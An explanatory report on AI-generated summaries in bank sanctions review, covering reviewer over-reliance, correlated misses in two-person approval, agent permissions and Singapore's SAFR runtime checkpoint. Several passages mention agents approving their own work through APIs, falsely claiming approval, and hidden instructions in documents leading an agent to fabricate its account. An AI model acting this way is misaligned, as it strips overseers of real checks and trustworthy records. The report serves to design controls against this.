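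A hypothetical bank has 10,000 alerts, of which 20 are true matches. Working without AI, its reviewers escalate 90% of the true matches and 20% of the false ones. The bank then introduces a tool that recommends "clear" for most alerts. The reviewers can still tell true matches from false ones as well as before, but they have become more reluctant to escalate.

| | Before the tool | With the tool |
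|---|---|---|
| True matches escalated (H) | 90% | 75% |
| False matches escalated (F) | 20% | about 7% |
| Discrimination (d') | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Threshold (c) | -0.22 | 0.39 |
| True matches missed | 2 | 5 |
| Needless escalations | 1,996 | about 736 |
| Alerts decided correctly | 80% | 93% |
| Escalations that were true matches | 0.9% | 2.0% |

Nearly every number a manager would normally check has improved. The team escalates far fewer harmless alerts, investigators find a true match in a larger share of the cases they receive, and overall accuracy rises from 80% to 93%. But the team now misses five of the 20 true matches instead of two. The bank is unlikely to notice, because nobody investigates an alert after a reviewer has cleared it. Even if someone did, a difference this small could be due to chance.

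The bank has in effect traded three more missed matches for 1,260 fewer needless escalations, or 420 for each miss. Some banks might accept that for low-risk alerts, but few would for sanctions, where one missed match can mean an illegal payment. Either way, the bank should make the choice deliberately, and here it has changed its risk tolerance without anyone deciding to.

An incomplete summary causes a different problem because it leaves the reviewer with less evidence. If the share transfer is missing, the true match looks like a false one. Suppose H falls to 75% for this reason while F stays at 20%. Then d' drops from 2.12 to about 1.52. Management could tell reviewers to be more suspicious, which can move their threshold but can't restore the missing information from page 83. To get H back to 90%, reviewers would therefore have to escalate about 41% of the false matches, or some 4,060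 alerts.

These formulas assume that the evidence for true and false matches follows two normal curves of equal width, which is a simplification because a real caseload includes many kinds of match. The distinction between discrimination and threshold still helps in interpreting the experiments, because in several of them accuracy changed little while the kinds of mistakes people made clearly changed.

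### What people did when the AI was wrong

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used signal detection theory to study how AI recommendations affect people's judgement. They gave 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words, some of them meant to mislead, and asked whether a particular theme was present. One group had no AI, three groups received AI recommendations that were right 70% of the time, and a fifth could use AI to explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

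Accuracy and d' did not differ significantly between the groups, but the thresholds did. People who received a recommendation needed less evidence than people without AI to say that the theme was present. Their threshold (c) shifted by 0.19 with a bare recommendation and by 0.34 when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as people without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people given a bare recommendation.

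Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to this shift as novices, but the evidence is weaker than it may seem. The "experts" were members of the public who knew more about this type of puzzle. Their knowledge predicted better discrimination but had no effect on the threshold. This shows that more knowledgeable people didn't have a different threshold in general. It doesn't show that a recommendation moved their threshold as far as it moved that of novices. An experienced sanctions analyst also differs from a keen puzzle solver in training, accountability and knowledge of the consequences of a mistake.

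In the puzzles, the recommendations shifted people towards saying "yes", which in sanctions screening would mean more escalations. The invented bank's reviewers moved the other way. People without AI were also very reluctant to say "yes" (c was about 1.16), so the recommendations brought people closer to neutral. In compliance too, recommendations could move a reviewer's threshold without affecting accuracy. But we can't predict from the puzzle experiment that a tool which mostly recommends "clear" will make reviewers clear more.

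Beck and colleagues' experiment comes closer to doing so. Workers who had to type in a correction objected less to both wrong and right figures. They were 68% accurate overall, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for who the workers were and how long they took. The extra work seems to have made people want a better reason to object, while the task stayed about as hard as before. In compliance review, where objecting to "clear" means opening a file and writing an explanation, the same reluctance would produce the invented bank's result.

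How often workers in the experiment caught an error also depended on its type. They caught a misspelling or wrong digit in the AI's figure 82% of the time, and a figure taken from the wrong year or category in the table about 77% of the time. When they had to understand the accounting rules to see that the figure was wrong, they caught it only 31% of the time. A misread year of birth is like a wrong digit, and a fact attached to the wrong relative is like a figure from the wrong category. The shareholder case is like the accounting errors, because every figure in it is correct and the reviewer has to know why the timing of a transfer matters.

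This is probably the closest experiment to compliance review, because people checked an AI's reading of a business document against the document itself. Its percentages may not apply to a bank, though. Compliance analysts know their rules better than online workers know emissions accounting, so 31% is probably too low for them. But two other differences would make errors harder to catch in a bank. The workers had the source table in front of them, while an analyst has to go looking for the source. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the workers' score were also wrong, while an analyst may see hundreds of good summaries before a bad one.

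Two results count against explaining over-reliance by first impressions or lack of effort. Workers treated the last seven figures the same way whether the first three were all right or all wrong, so a good or bad start did not give them a lasting impression of the AI. Ten tables may be too few for vigilance to fade, though. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers also made no difference, but it may have been too small, or workers may already have been trying their best.

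Workers who had expressed a favourable view of AI and automation in a survey a week earlier accepted more wrong figures. Sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers did not assign these attitudes at random, so other differences between the groups could explain the results. If attitudes are responsible, a bank that picks its keenest AI users to review the AI's work is choosing people who are more likely to miss its errors.

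The pathology study provides more useful evidence about trained professionals. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the level a common genetic test needs. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted assessments, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone followed a wrong prediction and became wrong. In 29 others, the AI helped an expert correct a mistake. The AI therefore introduced slightly more errors than it corrected at the 25% line, even though it brought the estimates closer to the truth on average. This can happen because a prediction can improve an estimate of 60% without changing any decision, while a small change to an estimate near 25% can move it to the wrong side of the line.

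These reversals were equally common with and without time pressure, at 19 in 280 assessments each. The errors were larger under time pressure, averaging about 28 percentage points in the reversed cases, compared with 19 without it. These figures are descriptive and come from few cases, so the similarity in frequency may be partly luck. Experts' estimates also vary from one occasion to the next, and no group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 reversals might have happened anyway. More experienced participants relied less on the AI, which suggests that a bank should worry most about its junior analysts. Participants who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more.

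The cadet study produced similar figures for a quick visual task. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from three features. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to answer, received advice they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In trials with AI advice where participants could check the answer by eye, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%.

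Those percentages understate the problem because they include all the trials in which the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The 7% in the pathology study is also a share of all assessments, so it has the same drawback. To know how well its reviewers would cope with a bad summary, a bank needs the rate among bad summaries. It can then multiply that rate by the number of bad summaries it expects in a year to estimate how many wrong decisions it will make.

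Training may explain some of the gap between cadets and the public, since cadets learn about AI in their course, but the groups also differed in other ways. The cadets scored 77% in practice rounds, while the public scored 52%, barely above chance, and so had more reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, but cadets were also more reluctant to change their answers in general, and the public had taken the test three years earlier, in 2022. The cadets did pay attention to the adviser's quality, switching in 8.5% of trials when they were told it was well tested and in 4.6% when told it was still in training, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

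In both studies, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. A compliance reviewer who reads the summary first has no earlier answer to defend, so these rates are more likely to be too low than too high for compliance work.

### Errors that leave no trace on the screen

Most of these experiments showed people a wrong answer and asked them to judge it, which tests for commission errors. The missing share transfer would lead to an omission error, which Kahn and colleagues say their design could not measure. Older research on automation in aviation and monitoring tasks did find omission errors, in which people overlooked problems that the system had failed to flag. That automation did not use AI, and a flight crew has many other things to watch. But a reviewer whose summary leaves out the transfer is in a similar position, because nothing on the screen gives them a reason to look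 further.

Programmers who use AI agents are in a similar position, because a program can run without showing an error and still be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes worked correctly, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced a defect with no obvious symptoms. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they did and the results. Participants were often highly confident while missing the hidden defects. They had usually run checks, but these were generic and could not have exposed the defect. Some saw evidence of the defect and misinterpreted it.

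A reviewer in the shareholder case could easily do the same. Comparing the two birth years with the passport and the sanctions list is a real check, and the summary passes it. The reviewer then feels more certain about the case, although the check had nothing to do with the share transfer. The reviewer can also provide evidence of review if the bank's procedures require it.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and Murad (2026) ran three user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. People missed small but consequential errors when they read a list of an AI agent's steps interspersed with summaries. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. If a bank asks its analysts whether a new tool helps them review better,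 they could therefore say yes enthusiastically even if it has not made them more accurate.

### People also reject good advice

Reviewers often ignore the AI's recommendations. The pathology experts switched from their first answer to the AI's side of the 25% line in only 67 of 560 assessments, and Rosbach and colleagues describe them as reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their initial view. The experts might have done better by being more selective about which suggestions they accepted, but the AI still reduced their average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

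Kahn and colleagues go further and report that people rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, among both cadets and the public. That would make distrust a much bigger problem than over-reliance, but the figure is probably far too high. Kahn and colleagues count people as following advice only if they changed their answer, so someone who was right from the start and kept their answer after receiving correct advice seems to count as having rejected it. The advice should have been correct in about half of the public's 1,592 trials, or roughly 800, and the study reports 718 rejections. It is hard to believe that people rejected nine out of ten pieces of correct advice, which supports this reading.

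Distrusting a system when it is right can also be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead.

In compliance, the harm from rejecting correct advice depends on what the advice was. Rejecting a correct "clear" wastes an investigator's time and delays an innocent customer, but rejecting a correct "escalate" may let a sanctioned party through, which is as bad as accepting a wrong "clear". An analyst who expects the next alert to be false could well make both of these last two mistakes, finding "clear" convincing and regarding "escalate" as another false alarm. Over-reliance and distrust would then both lead to missed matches, and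 a bank that measured only how often its analysts agreed with the tool could see a moderate figure and think they trusted it about the right amount.

Auditors, whose work is closer to compliance review than most of the jobs in these experiments, also sometimes rely too much on specialists and sometimes too little. *Evidence specificity and auditors' heuristic responses to human and non-human specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) reviews earlier research on how auditors use valuation specialists. In some studies, auditors failed to test the data and assumptions behind a specialist's estimate, and in others they ignored the specialist's work. An AI-generated summary has a similar role because it gives a reviewer a conclusion that would take a long time to reproduce. The comparison isn't exact, because an auditor can ask a specialist what they left out.

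How much people rely on AI can change. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI on people's decisions. It is unclear whether a warning would still work after an analyst had seen it on every file for a year.

### What banks and audit firms believe about their own reviewers

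Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework, and 34% chose automation bias, according to American Banker. Misaligned incentives came next at 27%, followed by a skills gap (21%) and staff using AI tools without approval (17%). Duffus had expected incentives or skills to come first.

The result may be compatible with the Chartis survey, in which 74% of banks left over-reliance out of their top five risks from generative AI, because the questions were different. Chartis let banks choose technical risks such as invented output, while Wolters Kluwer asked only about human ones. A bank could think that over-reliance is the worst of its human problems and that its technical problems are worse. Also, 34% is only a modest lead among four main answers.

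More importantly, neither survey measured what reviewers do. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as a behaviour, such as adopting a wrong output, rather than a feeling or an attitude. The bank professionals gave opinions about their colleagues or their industry. They may be right, but people who miss an error in a summary generally don't know they missed it, and neither do their managers.

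Seethamraju and Hecimovic studied how audit firms deal with automation bias, complacency and the loss of skills. They found firms prepared to manage these risks by controlling where staff use AI and by training early-career auditors. The study was qualitative and did not test whether these precautions work.

Research on human oversight in general has the same gap. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most of this research is either conceptual or based on controlled experiments with artificial tasks. A compliance analyst works on real files for months, with colleagues, quotas and a manager, and almost never learns which of the cleared cases were true matches. Half-hour experiments with a known right answer leave out most of these conditions. They can show that competent people accept wrong AI output, and that some errors are much harder to catch than others,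 but a bank that wants to know how often its own reviewers do so will have to test them.

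## How can AI tools break the separation between preparer and approver, and what restores it?

In a two-person approval, an error in an AI-generated summary does harm only if both the preparer and the approver miss it. BDO, an accounting and advisory firm, explains in *Modernizing Segregation of Duties* that segregation of duties exists so that nobody can start, approve, carry out and hide a transaction alone. An employee who wants to open an account for a sanctioned friend therefore has to recruit or deceive a colleague.

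A second approval should guard against honest mistakes as well as fraud. Mistakes are harder to stop because the approver has to notice something the preparer missed, whereas stopping fraud mainly requires the approver to be a different person. Two people who work from the same AI summary will tend to miss the same things. AI tools can also weaken the protection against fraud if one agent has permission to both prepare and approve, or if one administrator can change how the tool treats every case.

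Much of the advice on these problems comes from accounting firms, software vendors and law firms, some of which sell services to fix them. It is informed opinion and seldom includes measurements.

### When both people read the same summary

Suppose that each reviewer misses 10% of the errors that should change a decision. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If their misses are correlated, the share that gets past both is:

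P(both miss) = p² + rp(1 - p)

Here p is the share of errors each person misses, and r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (they miss exactly the same ones). The second term is the overlap that the correlation adds. With p = 0.1 and r = 0.6, the share of errors both people miss is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.064, or 6.4%.

| Correlation between misses (r) | Errors that both people miss | Preparer's misses that the approver catches |
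|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

The 0.6 is an illustration, not a measurement from a bank, but a small share of incomplete summaries can produce it. For example, 1,600 files might each contain one problem that should change the decision, with the preparer and approver both reading only the summaries. In 100 files, the summary omits the problem. In the other 1,500, the problem is visible, and each person independently misses 4%, or 60. Each person therefore misses 160 problems, or 10%. Both miss the 100 omitted problems and about 2 of the visible ones, a total of 102, or 6.4%.

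A third person who read the same summary would only reduce the total from 102 to 100. If the approver instead worked from the evidence and missed 10% independently of the preparer, about 16 problems would get past both. That figure is a best case, because some problems are hard for everyone, but the comparison suggests that a bank gains far more by changing what the approver reads than by adding approvers.

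Approvers who read only a preparer's write-up had this problem before AI. But the preparer had at least read the file, and a careless preparer affected only their own cases. If one model writes the summaries for every preparer and tends to leave out share transfers, the omission affects cases across the whole bank.

Bank of Singapore, OCBC's private banking arm, uses an AI tool called SOWA to draft source-of-wealth reports, which explain how a rich client got their money. The work began with a trial in August 2024, supported by a grant from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator (Bank of Singapore, *Case study*, 2025). In a Bank of Singapore announcement, relationship manager Ruth Yeo says she used to spend days going through emails and documents before writing a report, and now verifies the uploaded details and refines the draft. Managers then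 send the reports to internal review teams, according to The Straits Times (2025).

Those teams give the bank a real second check if they go back to the client's documents, but if they work mainly from the refined draft, everyone could miss an inheritance or a company sale that the tool left out.

The remedy is to give the approver either the evidence or a separately produced account of the file. In the shareholder case, the approver would open the company registry extract before reading the proposed decision. The bank has to decide in advance which documents an approver opens for each type of case, such as the registry extract and ownership history whenever a shareholder's name matches a sanctions list. If the tool picks the "key pages", it may leave out page 83 for the same reason it left the transfer out of the summary. The approver also needs a list of everything in the file, including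 any pages the software couldn't read.

A separate account could come from a colleague or another tool, working from the original documents with a different question. The first summary might cover whether the shareholder is the listed person, while the second could list everyone who has owned the shares in the past two years and how they got them. The approver then has two accounts that can disagree. Giving the same model the same prompt again is much less useful, because it may well repeat the same omission.

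Both options take time. At Suszek's 30 minutes a file, a full second reading of 1,000 files would take 500 hours a week, so few banks will do it for every alert. No experiment seems to have tested these remedies on two-person approval in compliance. The closest supporting evidence comes from Google, where security analysts who had the whole ticket in front of them often found factual errors to correct in AI-generated drafts.

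### When four eyes become two

Accountants call two-person approval the "four-eyes" principle. BDO's *Reviewing AI in Finance Processes* uses three versions of one invoice workflow to show how a firm can lose one of the two people's checks without removing an approval step from its procedures. In each version, an invoice arrives, a person or an AI tool creates a journal entry (the record of the transaction in the firm's accounts), and a reviewer posts it.

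| Version | Who creates the entry | Who checks and submits it | Who posts it | People involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Preparer | Preparer | Reviewer | 2 |
| AI drafts | AI | Preparer | Reviewer | 2 |
| AI submits | AI | Nobody checks; AI submits | Reviewer | 1 |

When AI drafts an entry and a preparer reviews it, BDO still sees effectively four eyes on the entry, so auditors can often test the process in the traditional way. When AI submits the entry itself, it becomes the preparer, and BDO expects auditors to examine the technology as well, including whether the automated control works and what outside assurance exists for the supplier's system.

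The same change is easy to make in compliance. A model drafts "likely false match, clear", an analyst checks the draft against the file, and an approver accepts it. Later, to save time, the bank lets the model send its drafts straight to the approver. The approver still sees a finished file and an "approve" button, but is now the only person who looks at the case. An approver who is used to files that a colleague has checked may not read these any more carefully. An AI agent that prepares customer files overnight has the same effect if the approver is the first person to open them in the morning.

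When AI drafts and a person submits, BDO's count is too generous for compliance. An accountant can compare a journal entry with a one-page invoice in seconds, so the preparer's check is probably real. Comparing a summary with a 140-page file takes much longer, and a preparer who skips it puts their name on the record without adding a second judgement. BDO asks whether a review is substantive or just a sign-off, but it lists summarising reports among the lower-risk uses of AI because a preparer stays responsible for the output. In compliance, the summary may be the only part of the file anyone reads, so a bank should not treat it as low-risk by default.

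When an AI tool submits the case, a bank can restore the separation by putting a human preparer back. It can also decide that one reviewer is enough, give that person the source documents and time to read them, and record the case as reviewed by one person. This may be sensible for simple cases, but the bank shouldn't call it a two-person approval.

### One agent with permission to do both jobs

Banks give employees separate permissions for preparing and approving cases. An AI agent may end up with both. For example, a project team might create one account for the agent with access to everything it could need, because that is quicker than working out the permissions for each task. The agent can then write a recommendation, accept it and close the alert.

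The problem is harder to see if agents work under employees' own logins. Suppose a preparer and an approver each let the same AI assistant process their queue. The log shows two names and two approvals, though one agent did all the work. The conflict may also be hidden when each system is checked alone. BDO points out that someone with no conflict within one application can still influence several stages of a process that spans applications. An agent that can edit the documents in one system and approve the case in another has the same kind of influence.

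The remedy is a separate identity for each role, with only the permissions that role needs. In guidance on securing agents in companies, OpenAI recommends treating agents as identifiable actors, distinct from the person or organisation responsible for them, and limiting their authority to the task. It also recommends stronger controls as the potential impact grows. A bank might divide the permissions like this:

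| Role | Permissions | No permission to |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing agent | Read the file, search registries, write a draft | Clear or escalate the alert |
| Approver | Read the file, accept or return the draft | Edit the draft or the evidence |
| Administrator of the tool | Propose changes to prompts, thresholds and data sources | Prepare or approve cases |

Nobody listed in the table can alter the log, because the rule is also meant to stop people from hiding what they did. The case system should reject an approval from any identity that edited the case and from any agent acting for the person who prepared it.

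Goh (2026), in *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, reports that the head of MAS, Chia Der Jiun, warned consumers against sharing their logins with AI agents. MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol to let financial institutions check an agent's identity and authority. The protocol won't govern a bank's own staff, but an employee who lends a login to an agent creates the same difficulty, because the system can't tell which of them acted. Tan (2026), in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*, quotes Chia's predecessor asking why a firm would give an AI agent looser limits than it gives an experienced portfolio manager. The comparison is reasonable, but an agent probably needs tighter limits than an experienced employee, because it can repeat a mistake across thousands of files within hours.

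Tech Policy Press reports that an internal AI agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. The incident happened outside compliance and didn't involve an agent approving its own work, so it supports tighter permissions in general but doesn't show how often the preparer and approver roles merge in a bank.

A bank can run the same model under one account as preparer and another as approver, and every permission check will pass. The separate accounts prevent one agent from acting alone, but both may misread the same registry extract because they use the same model.

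### Rules that only apply on the screen

Many applications stop preparers from approving their own cases by disabling the "approve" button on the screen. An AI agent often doesn't use the screen, and instead sends commands directly to the application through an application programming interface (API). If only the screen's code enforces the rule, the system may accept an approval from the same identity that prepared the case.

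An agent instructed to finish its queue may, without any malicious intent, try whichever commands are available, and these may include "approve". Telling the agent in its prompt never to approve its own work usually prevents this, but a permission check rejects the command every time.

So the underlying system has to enforce the rule by checking every approval command, whether it comes from a screen or a program. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026), Microsoft describes reaching the same conclusion with an agent that helps run cloud systems. Requiring human review limited how much the agent could do on its own, while giving it permanent credentials increased the risk. As a compromise, Microsoft moved control from the model to the software environment around it.

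LatticeFlow AI, a company that assesses AI systems, says that an agent must not be able to bypass the approval mechanism and that firms should log every approval decision. It also recommends showing the approver what the agent will do, why, and the possible consequences.

The system should record an approval only when it receives a valid command sent under the approver's identity, not on the basis of an agent's statement that it has approval. If a bank's system accepted a false claim of approval, like those Zhang found among coding agents, the case would go through without a second check.

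A bank can test in an afternoon whether its system stops preparers from approving their own cases. Someone logs in as a preparer on a test system, prepares a case, and sends the approval command directly through the API. If the case closes, only the user interface enforces the rule. It is hard to say how many banks would fail. Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, cites a figure from Treblle, which sells API monitoring, that 47% of APIs process requests without checking who sent them. Treblle has a commercial interest in the problem, and the figure isn't specific to banks, whose internal systems are probably better protected. But even a system that checks who sent a command may not check whether that person prepared the case.

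### Changes that decide thousands of cases

An administrator can change the outcome of a case without opening it. Suppose the bank's screening software scores each name match and creates an alert for any score of 80 or above. If the administrator raises the threshold to 85, and 1,000 of the bank's 10,000 alerts a year score below that, preparers and approvers will no longer see those 1,000 possible matches each year.

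Changes to a prompt are harder to notice. Someone who wants shorter summaries might add "leave out former shareholders". The summary would then omit the share transfer on page 83, and summaries of similar cases would omit theirs. Switching to a cheaper company registry could have the same effect if it lists only current owners. A dishonest administrator could use any of these changes to help a particular customer, and the approvals on each case would look normal.

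BDO treats this kind of power as equivalent to an ordinary conflict of permissions. Its examples are the ability to configure workflows, change approval paths, alter tolerance settings and build or trigger bots. Certavixx Technologies goes further in a consultation response to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. It argues that firms should govern the whole system that makes and carries out decisions, including the prompts, memory, tools, permissions and data as well as the model. Otherwise, two institutions could follow the same practices but control different things. This is one respondent's opinion, but the threshold example supports it, since testing the model would not reveal that somebody had removed 1,000 alerts before they reached it.

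Such changes therefore need their own approval. One person proposes the change, and another, who understands both the compliance risk and the software, accepts or rejects it. Before deciding, the approver should compare the results of the old and new versions on the same past cases, including some true matches, and review every case where they differ. For the shorter prompt, the comparison would show that the shareholder summary leaves out the transfer. An approver who looked only at the overall share of alerts cleared could miss the problem, because that share might barely change.

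The system should stamp each case with the versions of the model, prompt, rules and data sources that produced its summary. If a bad change gets through, the bank can then find the affected cases and review them again. A vendor's model update should go through the same process, so the contract has to require advance notice of updates.

In a small firm, the only person who knows how to edit the prompts may also approve cases. BDO accepts that full separation isn't always practical and suggests compensating controls, such as independent review, exception monitoring and supervisor approval. The firm could have an outside reviewer check the change log and a few affected cases each month. BDO also warns that an annual review of permissions isn't enough, because staff change roles and receive temporary access between reviews. An administrator who covers for an absent approver for a week can easily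 keep both sets of permissions for the rest of the year.

### Can a second model check the first?

Banks also use quality control, where someone re-examines a sample of finished cases. A second AI model could cheaply check every case. OCBC has a central system that monitors its AI models for accuracy, consistency and invented content, according to The Straits Times. But if quality control uses the same model as the original work, it may repeat the original mistakes, such as a misread date.

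Using another company's model should help with such errors, because different models have different weaknesses, but it may not help if the second model starts from what the first tool wrote. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how much language models defer to a tool's output. The models looked for security flaws in short pieces of C and C++ code, and the researchers also had the repaired version of each flawed piece.

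The researchers varied only the notes that an analysis tool supplied about the code. Some audits had no notes, some had true notes, and in two conditions the researchers planted false ones. A false assurance was a note that a missing safety check was present in flawed code, and a false alarm was a note that a check was missing from repaired code that had it. The study covered 916 pairs of flawed and repaired code, 11 model configurations from four vendors, and 16,572 audits.

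True notes raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. False assurances cut one DeepSeek model's detection of real flaws by 11 points compared with true notes about the same operations, and cut it by 13 to 19 points in four of seven other models. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it. A model tended to look for a check and find it when told it was missing, but tended not to look when told it was there.

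The equivalent in compliance would be a note such as "ownership history checked, no link to the listed person". A quality-control model may accept this note even when the registry extract is available, but it would probably examine "possible link to the listed person" much more carefully. A bank needs the opposite, because a false assurance does it far more harm than a false alarm.

Compliance files differ from program code, and the models examined only short, self-contained pieces, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a bank. But the models often accepted the false notes even though they had all the code they needed to refute them. In compliance, a model might have to search a registry or find one page among 140 to refute an assurance, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to do better.

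A bank could also make the checking model less accurate by giving it a checklist. In one of Liu and Gao's early tests, on 30 pairs, a DeepSeek model judged 10 pairs correctly without notes and 11 with them. When the researchers presented the notes as a checklist, it judged only 5 or 6 correctly, because it called more code safe once it had worked through the listed items. The test is far too small to settle anything, but a compliance checklist that omits "how did the shareholder get the shares?" could have the same effect.

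Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. The most promising instruction, to treat each assurance as a claim that needed checking, raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of code, but the gain did not replicate on new code. The researchers got better results by having a model check each note against the code in a separate request, then showing the auditing model which notes had failed. In a test on 300 new pairs, this raised accuracy by 12 points when the notes gave false assurances and did not reduce it when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

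A bank could copy this by having the second model check each claim in a summary separately against the source document. That would catch a misread birth year but not the missing share transfer. To catch omissions, the second model has to read the original file without seeing the summary, list the facts that could change the decision, and only then compare its list with the first model's summary.

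A second model that works this way could be more independent of the first summary than a human approver who reads only the summary, because it can read all 140 pages of every file. It may still miss the same things as the first model, so a bank that relies on it should have people check a sample of cases from the original documents, including cases where both models agreed.

### Singapore's proposed checks before an agent acts

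The most detailed public proposal for controlling what financial firms' AI agents do is Singapore's Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which MAS published as a white paper on 3 July 2026. MAS developed the paper with Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. Under SAFR, an agent proposes an action and a separate system decides whether it can go ahead. This check happens at runtime, after the agent decides to act but before the action is executed.

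Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the parts of the checkpoint, and Boksic quotes some of the finer detail. An action passes through it as follows:

1. The agent fills in a structured record, which SAFR calls a governance envelope. It sets out what the agent wants to do, why, and on what evidence. It also lists the tools the agent used, the data it retrieved and the checks it made.
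2. The system compares the agent's identity with a register of approved agents. This comes before any other check.
3. The system looks up the rules for that action in a "controls repository", which combines the firm's policies, legal requirements, product rules and any limits a customer has set. Some rules are simple tests, such as whether the agent has authority for the action. Others assess the quality of the evidence, and these often give a probability instead of a clear yes or no.
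4. A "disposition engine" applies the rules and chooses one of four outcomes. It can deny the action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or let it proceed while flagging it for monitoring (which SAFR calls "observe").
5. An audit log records the decision in a form that nobody can edit later without leaving a trace.

The engine's decision depends on five factors: whether the firm can reverse the action, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect a customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. If the engine escalates the action, the agent must wait for a person to approve it. The white paper criticises how firms now call in a human, often just through an email or a dashboard flag, with no deadline and no record of what happened next.

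In the shareholder case, an agent might propose closing the sanctions alert because the birth years differ. The register lists it as an approved preparing agent. If the rules let preparing agents only draft recommendations, the engine denies the closure, so the same agent cannot do both jobs. If the rules let agents close simple false matches, the outcome depends on the bank's other rules. The bank has reason to escalate because a sanctions decision is sensitive and it may not be able to recover a payment once it has opened the account. A rule requiring an ownership history for every shareholder match would also stop the closure. Without such a rule, the engine might allow it.

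Even if the engine escalates the case, the person who receives it starts with the agent's envelope. If the agent overlooked page 83, the envelope will contain two birth years and a tidy explanation. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore*, a commentary on the white paper, calls the checkpoint "the machine-speed equivalent of four-eyes approval". That comparison is fair for permissions, but a human approver should also ask whether the preparer looked for the right evidence. The engine can check this only if somebody anticipated the question and wrote a rule for it.

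Firms can connect agents to SAFR in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. The agent can produce the envelope itself before each action, or a gateway can intercept the commands an existing agent sends to other systems. The gateway protects better against an agent that bypasses the screen, but only if every route into the case system passes through it.

The log keeps the envelope as the agent submitted it, the authority the system checked it against, the rules applied, the outcome, the reasons for it and the time each stage took. Such records matter because, as Solozobov (2026) argues in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, organisations often find after a failure that their governance systems met the formal requirements but can't show what happened or why. In his analysis, simple rule-based software can supply a complete record of a decision, but agents make this especially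 difficult because they spread a decision over many steps, scatter the evidence and blur who was responsible. The argument is analytical and does not measure how often these problems occur.

A complete log can still be false because, as the white paper acknowledges, hidden instructions in a document could lead an agent to fabricate a consistent account of what it did. Boksic suggests comparing the envelope with an independent record of the agent's traffic. The suggestion is sound, although it describes what Treblle sells. If an agent reports "registry search completed, no further links found" and the traffic record shows that the registry timed out, the system can stop the case before an approver relies on the search. Because of the risk from hidden instructions, OpenAI's guidance recommends that firms prevent untrusted content from authorising important actions by itself, so a sentence in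 an applicant's own documents should never count as an approval.

SAFR is voluntary, and Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is not regulatory guidance, a supervisory expectation or a preview of either. Charltons Quantum expects inspectors to ask about it anyway, because earlier voluntary frameworks in Singapore came to shape how MAS supervises firms. Firms have applied SAFR to payments, client engagement and wealth management, where agents review documents and write structured assessments for compliance staff. Rajah & Tann credits these uses with greater efficiency and consistency but gives no error rates, so it is not yet clear whether the checkpoint catches mistakes that a human approver would have missed.

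## What do regulators require, and what have they penalised?

MAS has not committed to making SAFR mandatory, according to Fintech News Singapore, and much of what other regulators have published about AI in compliance review is also advice. But the duties that the review is meant to fulfil are binding. A British bank that moves money for someone on the sanctions list can be fined even if its staff honestly believed the match was false. Firms are therefore fairly free to decide how reviewers use AI-generated summaries, but they are responsible if an incorrect summary leads to a breach.

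### The United States leaves summaries out of its model guidance

On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 document that had been American banks' main guide to the risks of faulty models. The new version leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on managing the risks of models in anti-money-laundering systems.

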